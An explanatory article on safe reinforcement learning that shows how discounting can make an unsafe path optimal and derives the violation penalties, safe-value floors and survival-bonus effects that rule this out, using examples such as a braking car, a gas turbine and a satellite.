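# Safe reinforcement learning: when discounted rewards can outweigh a safety violation

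## How a discounted return can favour an unsafe path

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision, a fall or a damaged machine. These goals can conflict. Even an agent that maximises reward perfectly may head for a forbidden outcome, because the rewards on the way there add up to more than the reward for staying safe. Whether this can happen in a given task is largely a matter of arithmetic, which requires only a few definitions.

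### States, policies and returns

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there. In general the next state may depend partly on chance, but here each action has one fixed result in each state, which makes the ideas easier to see. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses the same deterministic setting, and much of the argument below follows it.

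A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Put the agent in a starting state, let it follow a policy, and it traces a path that pays a reward r_0 at the first step, r_1 at the second and so on for ever. The return of that path is

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of a reward with every further step into the future. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

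The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. The optimal value function gives the expected return under the best policy. An agent that knows the optimal value function adds each action's immediate reward to γ times the value of the next state, then takes the action with the largest total. Since this total includes nothing else, a forbidden state influences the choice only by changing the rewards.

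### The bound on every return

Suppose that no single step can pay less than r_min or more than r_max. The return then has limits too, and they come from a geometric sum. Write S for the total weight of the first n steps:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)

Multiply both sides by γ and subtract the result from the original. Every term cancels except the first and the last, which leaves (1 − γ)S = 1 − γ^n, and so

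S = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

As n grows, γ^n shrinks to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − γ). An infinite path with reward r_max at every step therefore has a return of r_max/(1 − γ), one with reward r_min at every step has a return of r_min/(1 − γ), and the returns of all other paths lie between these two values. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, every return is between 0 and 100.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The name is a little misleading because rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. It is better to read the quantity as the immediate reward equal in value to a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use a related time constant τ, with γ = e^(−1/τ). They caution that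 a distant reward can still affect the agent's choice if it is large enough, so the horizon that matters in practice depends on the rewards as well as on γ.

Discounting gives even an endless safe future a finite value, so a short, unsafe run of high rewards can have a higher return than staying safe for ever.

### Violations and the states that lead to them

A violation occurs when the agent enters a state that the designer has declared forbidden. Listing the forbidden states is usually easy. States that are not on the list, but from which the agent cannot avoid a violation, are harder to handle.

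Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is so fast and so close that it will do so even if it brakes at once. The emergency-braking test in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a simple model of motion in which the car covers each step at the speed it had when the step began. Under this model, with one-second steps, a car that starts at 20 metres a second and can slow by 5 metres a second in each step travels 20, 15, 10 and 5 metres under full braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 48 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time. It hits the pedestrian in the third second without braking and in the fourth with full braking. At 10 metres a second, the same car would need only 15 metres and could stop well short of the pedestrian.

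The car at 48 metres is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that it has not yet committed a violation but every course of action leads to one. The failure horizon, H, is the longest the agent can delay a violation from such a state. If the car's top speed is 20 metres a second, H is four steps, the time it takes to stop.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, drew this distinction before Thomas and colleagues, who acknowledge the similarity. They call an irrecoverable state "supercritical" and define a violation by its reward, so a step is fatal if its reward is below a set threshold. They were concerned with gas turbines, where more fuel gives more power but can also set off a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the machine. In their simulation, the fuel level runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.05 a step, while each step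 multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level. A very high reward can be a sign that the turbine is already in a supercritical state. For example, suppose the turbine arrives at fuel 0.9 and humming 2. By their formula, that step gives a reward of about 3.1, while the best policy averages only 1.166. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4 over the next four steps, and the fourth gives a reward of about −3.1, far below the fatal threshold of −1. Every other fuel schedule also leads to a fatal step by the fourth.

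The opposite of an irrecoverable state is one from which the agent can avoid violations for ever. The set of all such states is the viability kernel. The term comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within constraints. According to Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, Aubin introduced it at a meeting in 1985. In *Viability Kernel Approximation*, Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin define the kernel of a permitted region as the set of starting points from which at least one possible evolution never leaves that region. Massiani and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

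A state is in the kernel if at least one policy keeps the agent safe from there. A car at 20 metres a second and 60 metres from the pedestrian is inside the kernel because full braking avoids a collision, but a policy that never brakes will still hit the pedestrian. Hao and colleagues therefore work with a smaller set, the states that remain safe under the policy the agent is following.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, lists five definitions of safety. Under one of them, an agent is safe if it can return to each state it visits from any other state it visits, so a robot that rolls down a harmless slope it cannot climb has acted unsafely. The viability kernel gives a more useful test for the present question. Under that test, the robot is safe as long as it can keep avoiding the forbidden states, even if it cannot go back the way it came.

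A return is an infinite sum, so the model must specify what happens after a violation. Usually a violation, such as a car crash, leads to an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives the same reward at every step. The model also needs an assumption about H. Every path that leaves the kernel ends in a violation after finitely many steps, but there may be no single H that covers all such paths. For example, if a machine's coolant can only drain away and there is no limit on the starting amount, the coolant always runs out eventually, but for any H some starting amount lasts longer. Thomas and colleagues and Massiani and colleagues both rule out such cases by assuming that a single H exists for the whole task. That is plainly reasonable for a car with a top speed, but a designer would have to argue for it in cases of slow wear or slow depletion.

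### Two paths without a penalty

Now compare a safe path with an unsafe one when the designer has attached no penalty to the violation. The safe path stays in the viability kernel and pays 0.5 at every step for ever. The unsafe path pays 1 a step for H steps, then ends in an absorbing violation that pays nothing. By the geometric sum, their returns are

safe: 0.5/(1 − γ)

unsafe: (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

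Because the denominators are the same, the unsafe path has the higher return exactly when 1 − γ^H is greater than 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the safe path has a return of 50. An unsafe path that lasts 10 steps has a return of about 9.6, so an optimal agent takes the safe path. The unsafe path's return rises to 49.5 at 68 steps and 50.02 at 69 steps, when an optimal agent switches to the path that ends in a violation. At γ = 0.999, the switch comes at 693 steps.

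The unsafe path gives twice as much reward per step as the safe path, so it matches the safe path's discounted return if it lasts long enough to cover half of the total discount weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of that weight, which is where the figure of 69 comes from. Without discounting, the safe path would clearly be better. The unsafe path gives a total reward of 69 and then nothing, while the safe path reaches the same total by step 138 and keeps adding to it. Discounting changes the result because most of the safe path's reward comes late, when it has little weight.

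The difference in reward per step matters as much as the delay. At γ = 0.99, if the safe path earns 0.9 times as much per step as the unsafe path, the unsafe path must last 230 steps before it wins. If the safe path earns only 0.1 times as much, 11 steps are enough. The car's unsafe path lasts four steps, which hold only 3.9% of the total weight, so it wins only if careful driving earns less than about a twenty-fifth of the reward for reckless driving. A designer could easily create such a reward by accident. Rewarding speed and giving almost nothing for waiting behind a stopped bus comes close.

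Negative rewards make the problem worse, because an absorbing violation with zero reward then lets the agent escape them. If the reward is −0.1 at every step, staying safe forever has a return of −10 at γ = 0.99, while an immediate crash has a return of 0. Massiani and colleagues built an example with this flaw, in which a robot drives along a shelf. The robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time on the shelf, +1 per unit of time in the air if it goes over the ledge, and 0 once it has either broken on the ground or reached the far end. They use a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2, a fall that lasts one unit of time, and τ = 1. For a robot at the ledge, driving to safety at the far end has a return of about −0.99, and falling has a return of about +0.63. By their formula, any robot that starts within about 0.55 of the ledge maximises its return by driving off. Even without the reward for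 falling, the robot at the ledge would do better to drive off, because the fall would have a return of 0 rather than −0.99.

In all these cases the agent has solved its problem correctly, so more training or a better search would only lead it to the violation more reliably. Hans and colleagues had briefly noted that an optimal policy need not be safe.

### What a designer must know

To rule such an outcome out, a designer can compare the best that any unsafe path could pay with the worst that staying safe could pay. Let Z stand for the return from the moment of violation onwards, and suppose that a violation never pays better than r_max a step. Then an unsafe path that lasts H steps is worth at most

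r_max (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) + γ^H Z

We compare this expression with the safe floor, a proven lower bound on the return the agent can get without a violation from any state in the viability kernel. If the floor is higher than the expression, no unsafe path can be optimal. If it is lower, the comparison does not determine whether the agent will choose a violation.

So there are five things to find out: the reward bounds, the discount factor γ, the failure horizon H, the safe floor and what follows a violation. The designer chooses γ and usually knows the reward bounds. H depends on the physics of the task. It is counted from an irrecoverable state, but the agent also receives a reward for the step into that state, so an agent that has not yet taken that step can collect H + 1 rewards before the violation.

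Suppose again that the car earns rewards from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and nothing after a crash. Four steps plus the one that crosses the line are worth at most 4.90. If the designer can prove that careful driving always earns at least 0.05 a step, its return is at least 5, which is more than the car can get by crashing. This is hard to prove, and Thomas and colleagues fall back on the only lower bound that requires no knowledge of the task, r_min/(1 − γ), which is zero here. Even one step at full reward exceeds that bound, so the agent could still prefer the unsafe path. The designer must either prove a higher bound or make Z negative by adding a penalty.

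## Calculating a penalty that makes every unsafe path worse

A penalty makes Z, the return from the moment of violation onwards, negative. The designer can apply a penalty C at every step after the violation, or a single penalty K when it happens. Either penalty must be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by leaving the viability kernel. Thomas and colleagues proved that a formula gives a sufficient C. The formula uses only the reward bounds, the discount factor and the failure horizon, so a designer can apply it without knowing which states are irrecoverable.

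### Deriving the bound

The model is again deterministic, and every step after an absorbing violation gives a reward of −C. An action is safe if it leads to a state in the kernel, and unsafe if it leads to a forbidden or irrecoverable state. The aim is to choose C so that, in any state with both kinds of action, every safe action has a higher optimal return than every unsafe one.

Start with the unsafe action. Thomas and colleagues take it that a violation follows within H steps. Until then the agent can earn at most r_max a step, and afterwards it receives −C for ever. The first H steps carry a total weight of (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) and all later steps carry γ^H/(1 − γ), so the return is at most

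[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H]/(1 − γ)

An earlier violation cannot yield a higher return as long as −C is less than r_max, because it only replaces possible rewards of r_max with penalties of C.

The safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations for ever. Even if every step from then on pays the minimum, the return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore certain to win if

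[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H]/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ)

Multiply both sides by 1 − γ, which is positive:

r_max − r_max γ^H − C γ^H < r_min

Collect the terms in γ^H on the right and the others on the left:

r_max − r_min < γ^H (C + r_max)

Finally, divide by γ^H and subtract r_max:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The division requires γ > 0. An agent with γ = 0 ignores all rewards after the current step, so no later penalty can deter it.

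With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C must exceed 0.1057. At C = 0.106, an unsafe path returns at most −0.02, while a safe path returns at least 0.

The result for single choices extends to whole paths. Every state in the kernel has at least one safe action. An optimal agent that starts in the kernel takes a safe action, which keeps it in the kernel. The same comparison applies at every later step, so the agent never commits a violation.

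In the second-to-last line, C + r_max is the drop from the best task reward to the reward after a violation, and it must be more than 1/γ^H times the range of task rewards. Adding a constant to every task reward leaves the range unchanged but lowers the required C by the same amount. If the rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, C must exceed 1.106 rather than 0.106. The equivalent one-off penalty rises from 10.6 to 110.6, because it must now also cancel the benefit of escaping an endless series of negative task rewards. A bonus for every step without a violation lowers the required penalty, and Thomas and colleagues removed such an "alive bonus" from their test tasks so that the reward would not already encode safety.

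### An extra step in the count

The proof has a small gap. The assumption about H counts steps from an irrecoverable state, whereas the lemma compares actions that the agent takes one step earlier. That earlier step also pays a reward and puts the violation off to step H + 1, so on a strict reading the condition should be

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H+1) − r_max

A small example confirms this. In state A the agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it in A, or jump, which gives a reward of 1 and takes it to state B. In B every action gives a reward of 1 and leads to an absorbing violation, so B is irrecoverable and H is 1. At γ = 0.9 the published formula requires C to be above 0.111, so C = 0.12 satisfies it. Waiting forever has a return of 0. Jumping has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 0.12/0.1, or about 0.93, so an optimal agent jumps. The strict formula requires C to be above 0.235,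 the value at which the return from jumping falls to zero.

Other proofs avoid the gap. The discrete-time threshold of Massiani and colleagues has a separate term for the reward on the step out of the kernel. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (2023) uses costs instead of rewards and compares states instead of actions. It counts N steps from the doomed state, so its exponent N is correct. A designer could also keep the published formula and count H from the unsafe action.

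The correction multiplies C + r_max by 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, this increases the sum by 1%, and with H = 10 and rewards from 0 to 1, it raises the one-off penalty from 10.6 to 11.7, roughly the value of one more reward. At γ = 0.6, the sum increases by 67%. There is no good reason to leave the correction out, since it adds little to the penalty when γ is close to 1 and matters when γ is smaller.

### Penalties for rewards between 0 and 1

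For this reward range, the published condition reduces to C > 1/γ^H − 1, and K is C/(1 − γ). The penalty has to exceed the thresholds in the table, which are rounded. The first row is for the braking car with its four-step horizon, and the second uses the discount factor and planning horizon from the experiments of Thomas and colleagues.

| γ | H | C (published) | K (published) | C (strict) | K (strict) |
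|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.041 | 4.10 | 0.052 | 5.15 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 0.117 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 2.19 | 21.9 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 164 | 411 | 275 | 687 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 23,200 | 2.32 million | 23,400 | 2.34 million |

When γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9 at H = 10, C rises almost eighteenfold but K less than doubles, because the factor that converts C into K drops from 100 to 10. K is easier to judge at a glance. As γ approaches 1, the strict K approaches H + 1, the number of full rewards the penalty has to cancel.

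In the last row, the failure takes much longer to occur than the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,001 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so it must be in the millions to offset returns of at most 100. Massiani and colleagues also point out that the required penalty grows exponentially for short-sighted agents. A penalty that large is hard to use in practice, and the designer would do better to reconsider γ or H.

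### What the guarantee depends on

The proof depends on each of its assumptions. If they all hold, then with γ = 0.99, H = 10 and a one-off penalty of 11.7, the best unsafe path collects 11 rewards worth 10.47 after discounting and incurs a penalty worth 10.48, so it cannot beat even a safe path that earns no reward.

**Bounded rewards** limit how much an unsafe path can earn and how little a safe one can. Suppose the designer assumes a maximum of 1, but a reckless manoeuvre earns 5 a step. The 11 discounted rewards then total 52.3, or 41.9 after the penalty, which is more than the discounted total for a safe path that earns 0.4 a step for ever. This can easily happen when the bounds come from data. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues takes r_min and r_max from the rewards observed so far and recalculates C after every episode, so C may be too small until the agent encounters the highest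 reward.

**The failure horizon** limits how far discounting can shrink the penalty. If the agent can in fact delay the violation for 100 steps, a penalty of 11.7 has a present value of only 4.3, against as much as 63 in rewards. If the delay has no limit, as with the machine that slowly loses coolant, no fixed penalty is enough for every starting state. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) still use the failure-horizon assumption, almost word for word, in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, but for a different purpose. They train on recorded data with few or no violations, such as robot runs that a supervisor stopped just before a collision, and need to recognise the states from which a collision was already inevitable.

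Discounting causes a similar difficulty for Xue and colleagues' method, which gives each state a safety value that is positive if the state leads to a violation. If safe states are labeled −1 and violations +1, a state that leads to a violation in t steps has the value 2γ^t − 1 under a perfect model. This value is positive only if γ^t is above one half, so the method misses a violation 10 steps away unless γ is above 0.933. As part of their remedy, Xue and colleagues propose shortening the delay by having a language model write a stricter definition of a violation that also covers states close to the real violations.

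The same idea can reduce a penalty. If the designer adds only states that are already irrecoverable to the forbidden list, the kernel stays the same and H may shrink but cannot grow. At γ = 0.6, cutting H from 10 to 5 lowers the strict C from 275 to 20.4. Forbidding a recoverable state could do harm, though, because it may make other states irrecoverable, and some of these may take longer to fail.

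**Absorbing violations** prevent the agent from earning the penalty back. If a fallen robot can get up and again earn a reward of 1 per step, its future rewards are worth 100 at that moment, far more than the penalty of 11.7 it just received.

The lemma compares safe actions with unsafe ones, so it applies only where a safe action exists. Every state in the kernel has one by definition. The car that is 48 metres from the pedestrian at 20 metres a second has none, so the lemma does not apply to it. The penalty still affects what the car does. Discounting makes a later penalty smaller, so if rewards are otherwise equal, the agent will delay the collision for as long as it can. For a braking car, a later collision is also a slower one, but in other tasks a later violation is not necessarily milder.

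The proof also assumes that each action has a fixed outcome and that the agent maximises the return exactly. If outcomes are random, even the best action may carry some risk. Many training methods deliberately break the second assumption by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the agent's choices so that it keeps exploring. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a high enough temperature makes the bonus outweigh any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

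With n actions, the entropy bonus can be as much as the temperature times the natural logarithm of n at each step. At a temperature of 1 and with four actions, that is 1.39 a step, more than the entire reward range of 0 to 1. A designer could add this amount to r_max in the formula, so that safe actions would again rank above unsafe ones. But an agent trained this way chooses every action with some probability, so it would still occasionally take an unsafe one. Thomas and colleagues' practical algorithm builds on a method of this kind, soft actor-critic, so their lemma does not strictly cover the agents they trained.

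### Mistaking C for K

The conversion between the two penalties is another geometric sum. A charge of C at every step, starting on arrival in the forbidden state, adds up to

K = C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ)

The formula of Thomas and colleagues gives C, a penalty that repeats at every step after a violation, without end. Most programs instead end the episode at the violation. If such a program subtracts C only once, the penalty is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

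Charging the penalty only once removes almost all of the protection. When H = 10 and there is no penalty, the 11-step unsafe path beats any safe path that earns less than 0.1047 a step. Charging the strict C of 0.117 once lowers that threshold only to 0.1036. The program would still look correct because the penalty is there, has the right sign and came from the right formula.

Thomas and colleagues make the conversion in the learning rule, which replaces the estimated value of the next state with −C/(1 − γ) when that state is a violation. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter, a component that corrects the actions of another policy. The filter earns 1 for every step inside a set of states and actions that are safe and that its learned model predicts with confidence. When it leaves the set, the episode ends and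 it receives a single reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is the one-off form of C = 1.

In a deterministic version of that task, the lemma would require no penalty, because the filter's only reward is for staying inside. This makes r_min and r_max both 1, so any C above −1 is enough. The penalty is still useful because it makes the values range from −1/(1 − γ) for immediate failure to 1/(1 − γ) for no failure, and Eisele and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected time to failure from each value. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps.

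The opposite mistake is to apply the penalty K at every step. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 11.7 then adds up to 1,170. The optimal policy remains safe, but the values the agent has to learn cover a far wider range than the task requires.

Timing can cause two smaller errors. In the update of Thomas and colleagues, the penalty belongs to the next state, so the program multiplies it by γ. If a program instead subtracts K from the reward for the step that causes the violation, the penalty isn't discounted and is stronger by a factor of 1/γ, which errs on the side of safety. Time limits can weaken the penalty. Suppose a simulator keeps running after a violation and applies a penalty of C at each of the 100 steps left before the limit, and the learning code assigns zero value to everything after the limit. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to only 63% of K.

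### When a smaller penalty is enough

The strict formula cannot be improved without more information about the task. The example with states A and B already reaches the limit for H = 1. For longer horizons, we can replace B with a chain of H irrecoverable states that each give a reward of r_max, and set the reward for waiting to r_min. Any smaller C would then make the chain more attractive than waiting. A formula that uses only r_min, r_max, γ and H gives the same C for every task with those four values, so that C must be large enough for this task too.

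The bound assumes the highest reward at every step of the unsafe path, the longest possible delay and the lowest reward at every step of the safe path, but few real tasks combine all three. For example, at γ = 0.99 and H = 10, an agent that can safely get a reward of 0.5 per step needs no penalty, yet the formula still requires a K of 11.7.

An oversized penalty can make learning harder, although in theory it does no harm because an agent that never commits a violation never incurs it. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand at higher values, their agents committed fewer violations but gained reward more slowly. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, because very large ones can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems.

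In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for that smallest penalty in tasks without discounting, where each episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. In one test, they tried penalties from 0 to 5 on a grid with a pool of lava, where each of the agent's actions had a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning.

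In a deterministic task where the agent can reach a safe goal, their formula multiplies the reward range by the length of the longest possible episode, counting only policies that are sure to finish. With random outcomes, it also divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of staying safe. They illustrate the formula with a short chain in which every move gives a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two. The reward range is 1 and the longest episode has two moves, so the penalty must exceed 2. This threshold is exact because the agent gets a total of −2 for reaching the goal and will prefer the unsafe state if its total there is any higher.

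Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any penalty below their threshold makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards. A small change to their chain gives a counterexample. If the final move to the goal has a reward of 10 instead of −1, the range of rewards becomes 11, and the formula requires a penalty above 22. But even with no added penalty, the route to the goal has a return of 9 and entering the unsafe state has a return of −1, so the agent already prefers the goal. Their threshold is therefore sufficient but not always the smallest, like that of Thomas and colleagues.

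Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar rule for deterministic tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. They set the penalty for a step in an unwanted region by multiplying the ordinary step penalty by a factor at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the agent might need. Even that detour is then penalized no more than one step inside the region. Each worse kind of outcome multiplies the penalty by the same factor again, so overestimating the factor inflates the largest penalties most. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a factor of 50, the successive penalties are 5, 250 and 12,500. Doubling the factor to 100 raises the last of them to 100,000.

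Leahy and colleagues need the full multiple for their proofs, but report that a smaller one often gives the same behaviour and speeds up learning. They also found that the penalties made it harder for their agents to settle on a good policy, so they first trained the agents to reach the goals and then added the penalties.

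## Estimating what staying safe is worth

The penalty formula uses the crudest safe floor, r_min/(1 − γ), which is the return from earning r_min at every step for ever. A designer who can prove a higher floor needs a smaller penalty. Call the floor F, and let f = (1 − γ)F be the steady reward per step that gives the same return. With f in place of r_min, the strict condition becomes

C > (r_max − f)/γ^(H+1) − r_max

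Raising F by 1 lowers the one-off penalty K by 1/γ^(H+1). At γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the reduction is 3.2, because the penalty can arrive 11 steps late, when it is discounted to 31% of its size. The agent could leave the viability kernel from any state in it, so the floor has to hold from every one of those states, not just on average over typical ones.

### Values inside and outside the kernel

Massiani and colleagues' condition for continuous-time systems is that every state outside the kernel, with the penalty included, must have a lower value than every state inside it. A state's value is the best return available from it, but for states inside the kernel, only policies that never lead to a violation count.

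This is enough because no policy that leaves the kernel can then be optimal. Switching to a safe policy just before the exit leaves the rewards up to that point unchanged. The modified policy then continues from a state inside the kernel, while the original continues from one outside it, so the modified policy has the higher return.

In discrete time, the step out of the kernel has a reward of its own. Suppose a machine earns nothing while it idles, and can make one move that earns 1 but puts it in a forbidden state, where it pays K = 0.5. The forbidden state is worth −0.5 and idling is worth 0, so the condition holds. But at γ = 0.9 the move is worth 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and an optimal agent makes it. For discrete time, Massiani and colleagues therefore add the best reward for a step that ends outside the kernel to one side of the comparison, and the worst reward for a step that stays inside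 to the other. Their threshold is

K > [R_U (1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_safe]/γ^H

where

- R_U is the highest task reward in any state outside the kernel (or 0 if all of them are negative, since a failed agent earns 0 from then on);
- R_out is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel, including a step that starts inside it;
- R_in is the lowest reward for any step that stays inside;
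- V_safe is the value of the worst state inside the kernel.

The first term is the most reward an agent can collect once it is outside. The second is the reward it can gain on the crossing step, divided by γ because that step comes before the others. V_safe is the value the agent gives up by leaving, and dividing by γ^H accounts for a penalty that arrives H steps later.

With γ = 0.9, H = 10 and the crudest inputs (rewards from 0 to 1 and V_safe = 0), K must exceed 22.9. The strict formula gave 21.9. The two differ by exactly one reward because Massiani and colleagues let the agent earn one last task reward in the forbidden state when it receives the penalty.

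Their condition makes every safe action better than every unsafe one, even a safe action with a poor immediate reward. This is stricter than necessary, because an optimal agent only has to prefer the best safe action to the unsafe ones. If V_safe is 5 in the same task and some safe steps give no reward, their threshold is 8.5, while a comparison with the best safe action gives 6.9. The formula with f uses the best safe action.

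Massiani and colleagues also prove that for any K above the threshold, however large, the optimal policy is the best of all the safe policies. A safe policy never incurs the penalty K, so its return doesn't depend on K.

The exact result no longer holds with an entropy bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that no finite penalty then recovers the constrained optimum, because the agent still occasionally takes an unsafe action. A large enough penalty brings the policy arbitrarily close to that optimum. Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, an agent that always takes the most probable action is safe.

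### Which rewards raise the threshold

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a simplified satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes, at a distance of 1 from the planet's centre, or loses radio contact, at a distance of 15. Its task is to settle at a distance of 10. Massiani and colleagues divided the states into a grid, used one-second steps and γ = 0.6, and computed the values for several reward functions.

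When the only reward is 1 for resting at the target, any penalty above zero is enough, because every state in the kernel can reach the target and no state outside the kernel yields any reward. But a reward this sparse is hard to learn from, so designers usually replace it with one that gives more guidance.

One replacement gives a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is within 1 of the target distance, whatever its speed. A satellite that passes through this band too fast to stop still collects the reward, although it is already outside the kernel. The penalty needed rises to 111, but at γ = 0.6 a penalty of that size nine steps later is worth only 1.1 now.

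Another replacement deducts 1 for moving fast and a further amount for using the thruster. Some satellites inside the kernel must do both to survive, so their values are strongly negative, and failure would end the deductions. Here the penalty must be at least 136. Even then, only a threshold between −4.54 and −4.53 separates the values inside the kernel from those outside. Using zero as the threshold would identify only part of the kernel, and there might be no way to stay within that part.

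The terms in the threshold show which added rewards are harmless. Massiani and colleagues call a reward benign if it is positive inside the kernel or negative outside it, because it can then only widen the gap between the two sets of values. The designer rarely knows the kernel's exact boundary but can often identify states that are clearly inside or outside it. For the satellite, giving the position reward only at low speed would probably make it benign.

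In discrete time this rule needs some care, because a step that leaves the kernel starts inside it. A bonus for a risky manoeuvre is not benign if the manoeuvre takes the agent out of the kernel. A bonus for being in a certain state, whatever the agent does there, can also raise the computed threshold, because the formula may take R_out from that state and R_in from another. This bonus does not raise the penalty actually needed, because the safe and unsafe actions in that state both earn it.

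When the original task reward matters, a penalty on violations is better than benign rewards, because benign rewards can change which safe policy is best and the penalty cannot.

### Bonuses for staying upright

Many walking tasks give the agent a constant bonus d for each step on which it has not fallen. If the agent instead received d at every step forever, including after a violation, every return would rise by d/(1 − γ) and its choices would not change. The survival bonus differs only in that it stops at the violation, so it has the same effect on the agent's choices as a penalty of C = d at every later step.

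This is why such a bonus lowers the required C by the size of the bonus. When rewards range from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a bonus of 0.12 is enough without any penalty.

Thomas and colleagues included a version of their baseline with the bonus restored and C set to zero. By this arithmetic, that version still penalized violations through the bonus.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) gives another example of escape from negative rewards, using a pendulum whose episode ends if it strays too far. The paper suggests using positive rewards instead, which avoids tuning a bonus or a penalty. Positive rewards remove the incentive to escape, but high rewards on the way to a violation can still attract the agent.

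A bonus larger than necessary can hurt training, although in theory it is as harmless as a penalty larger than necessary. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and scored the trained policies without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. With no bonus, the agent struggled to discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. Standing still probably earned so much that walking added little and risked a fall. In a hopping task in *Viability of Future Actions*, some agents trained with a strong entropy bonus also stood still and collected only the reward for being upright.

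A survival bonus can also discourage an agent from completing a task, because success ends the bonus too. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every step before that gives a bonus of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, avoiding the goal forever gives a discounted return of 20, so an optimal agent never finishes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour such delays. It contrasts them with potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

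A survival bonus can be put in this form by setting Φ to −d/(1 − γ) in every nonterminal state and to 0 after the episode ends. Each step then earns d, except the last, which earns d/(1 − γ), the discounted total the agent would have collected by continuing forever. The usual survival bonuses leave out that final reward, so they discourage every kind of ending. A penalty that applies only to violations doesn't have this side effect.

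The constant can also enter by accident. Some systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned function can leave its fit to the data unchanged but alter whether ending the episode is desirable. A penalty calculated for one trained version may then be too small for the next. The paper describes fixing the zero point by extending each finished episode with endless steps in an absorbing state where the reward is 0.

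### A floor from a fallback policy

V_safe is usually the hardest input to obtain, because finding it means solving the problem the agent is meant to solve. Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. Their program tracks the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates so far, and applies its current estimate as the penalty whenever the agent enters the lava. This is convenient, but the estimates start at zero, so the early penalties come with no guarantee.

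A designer can get a proven lower bound on V_safe from a single policy that is known to be safe, even a mediocre one, because V_safe is the best return any safe policy can achieve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) builds such a policy from two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot to a safe state of rest, and a second policy holds it there. A running robot, for example, would stop and then stand upright. Bastani uses this fallback to override unsafe actions, but its return is also a lower bound on V_safe.

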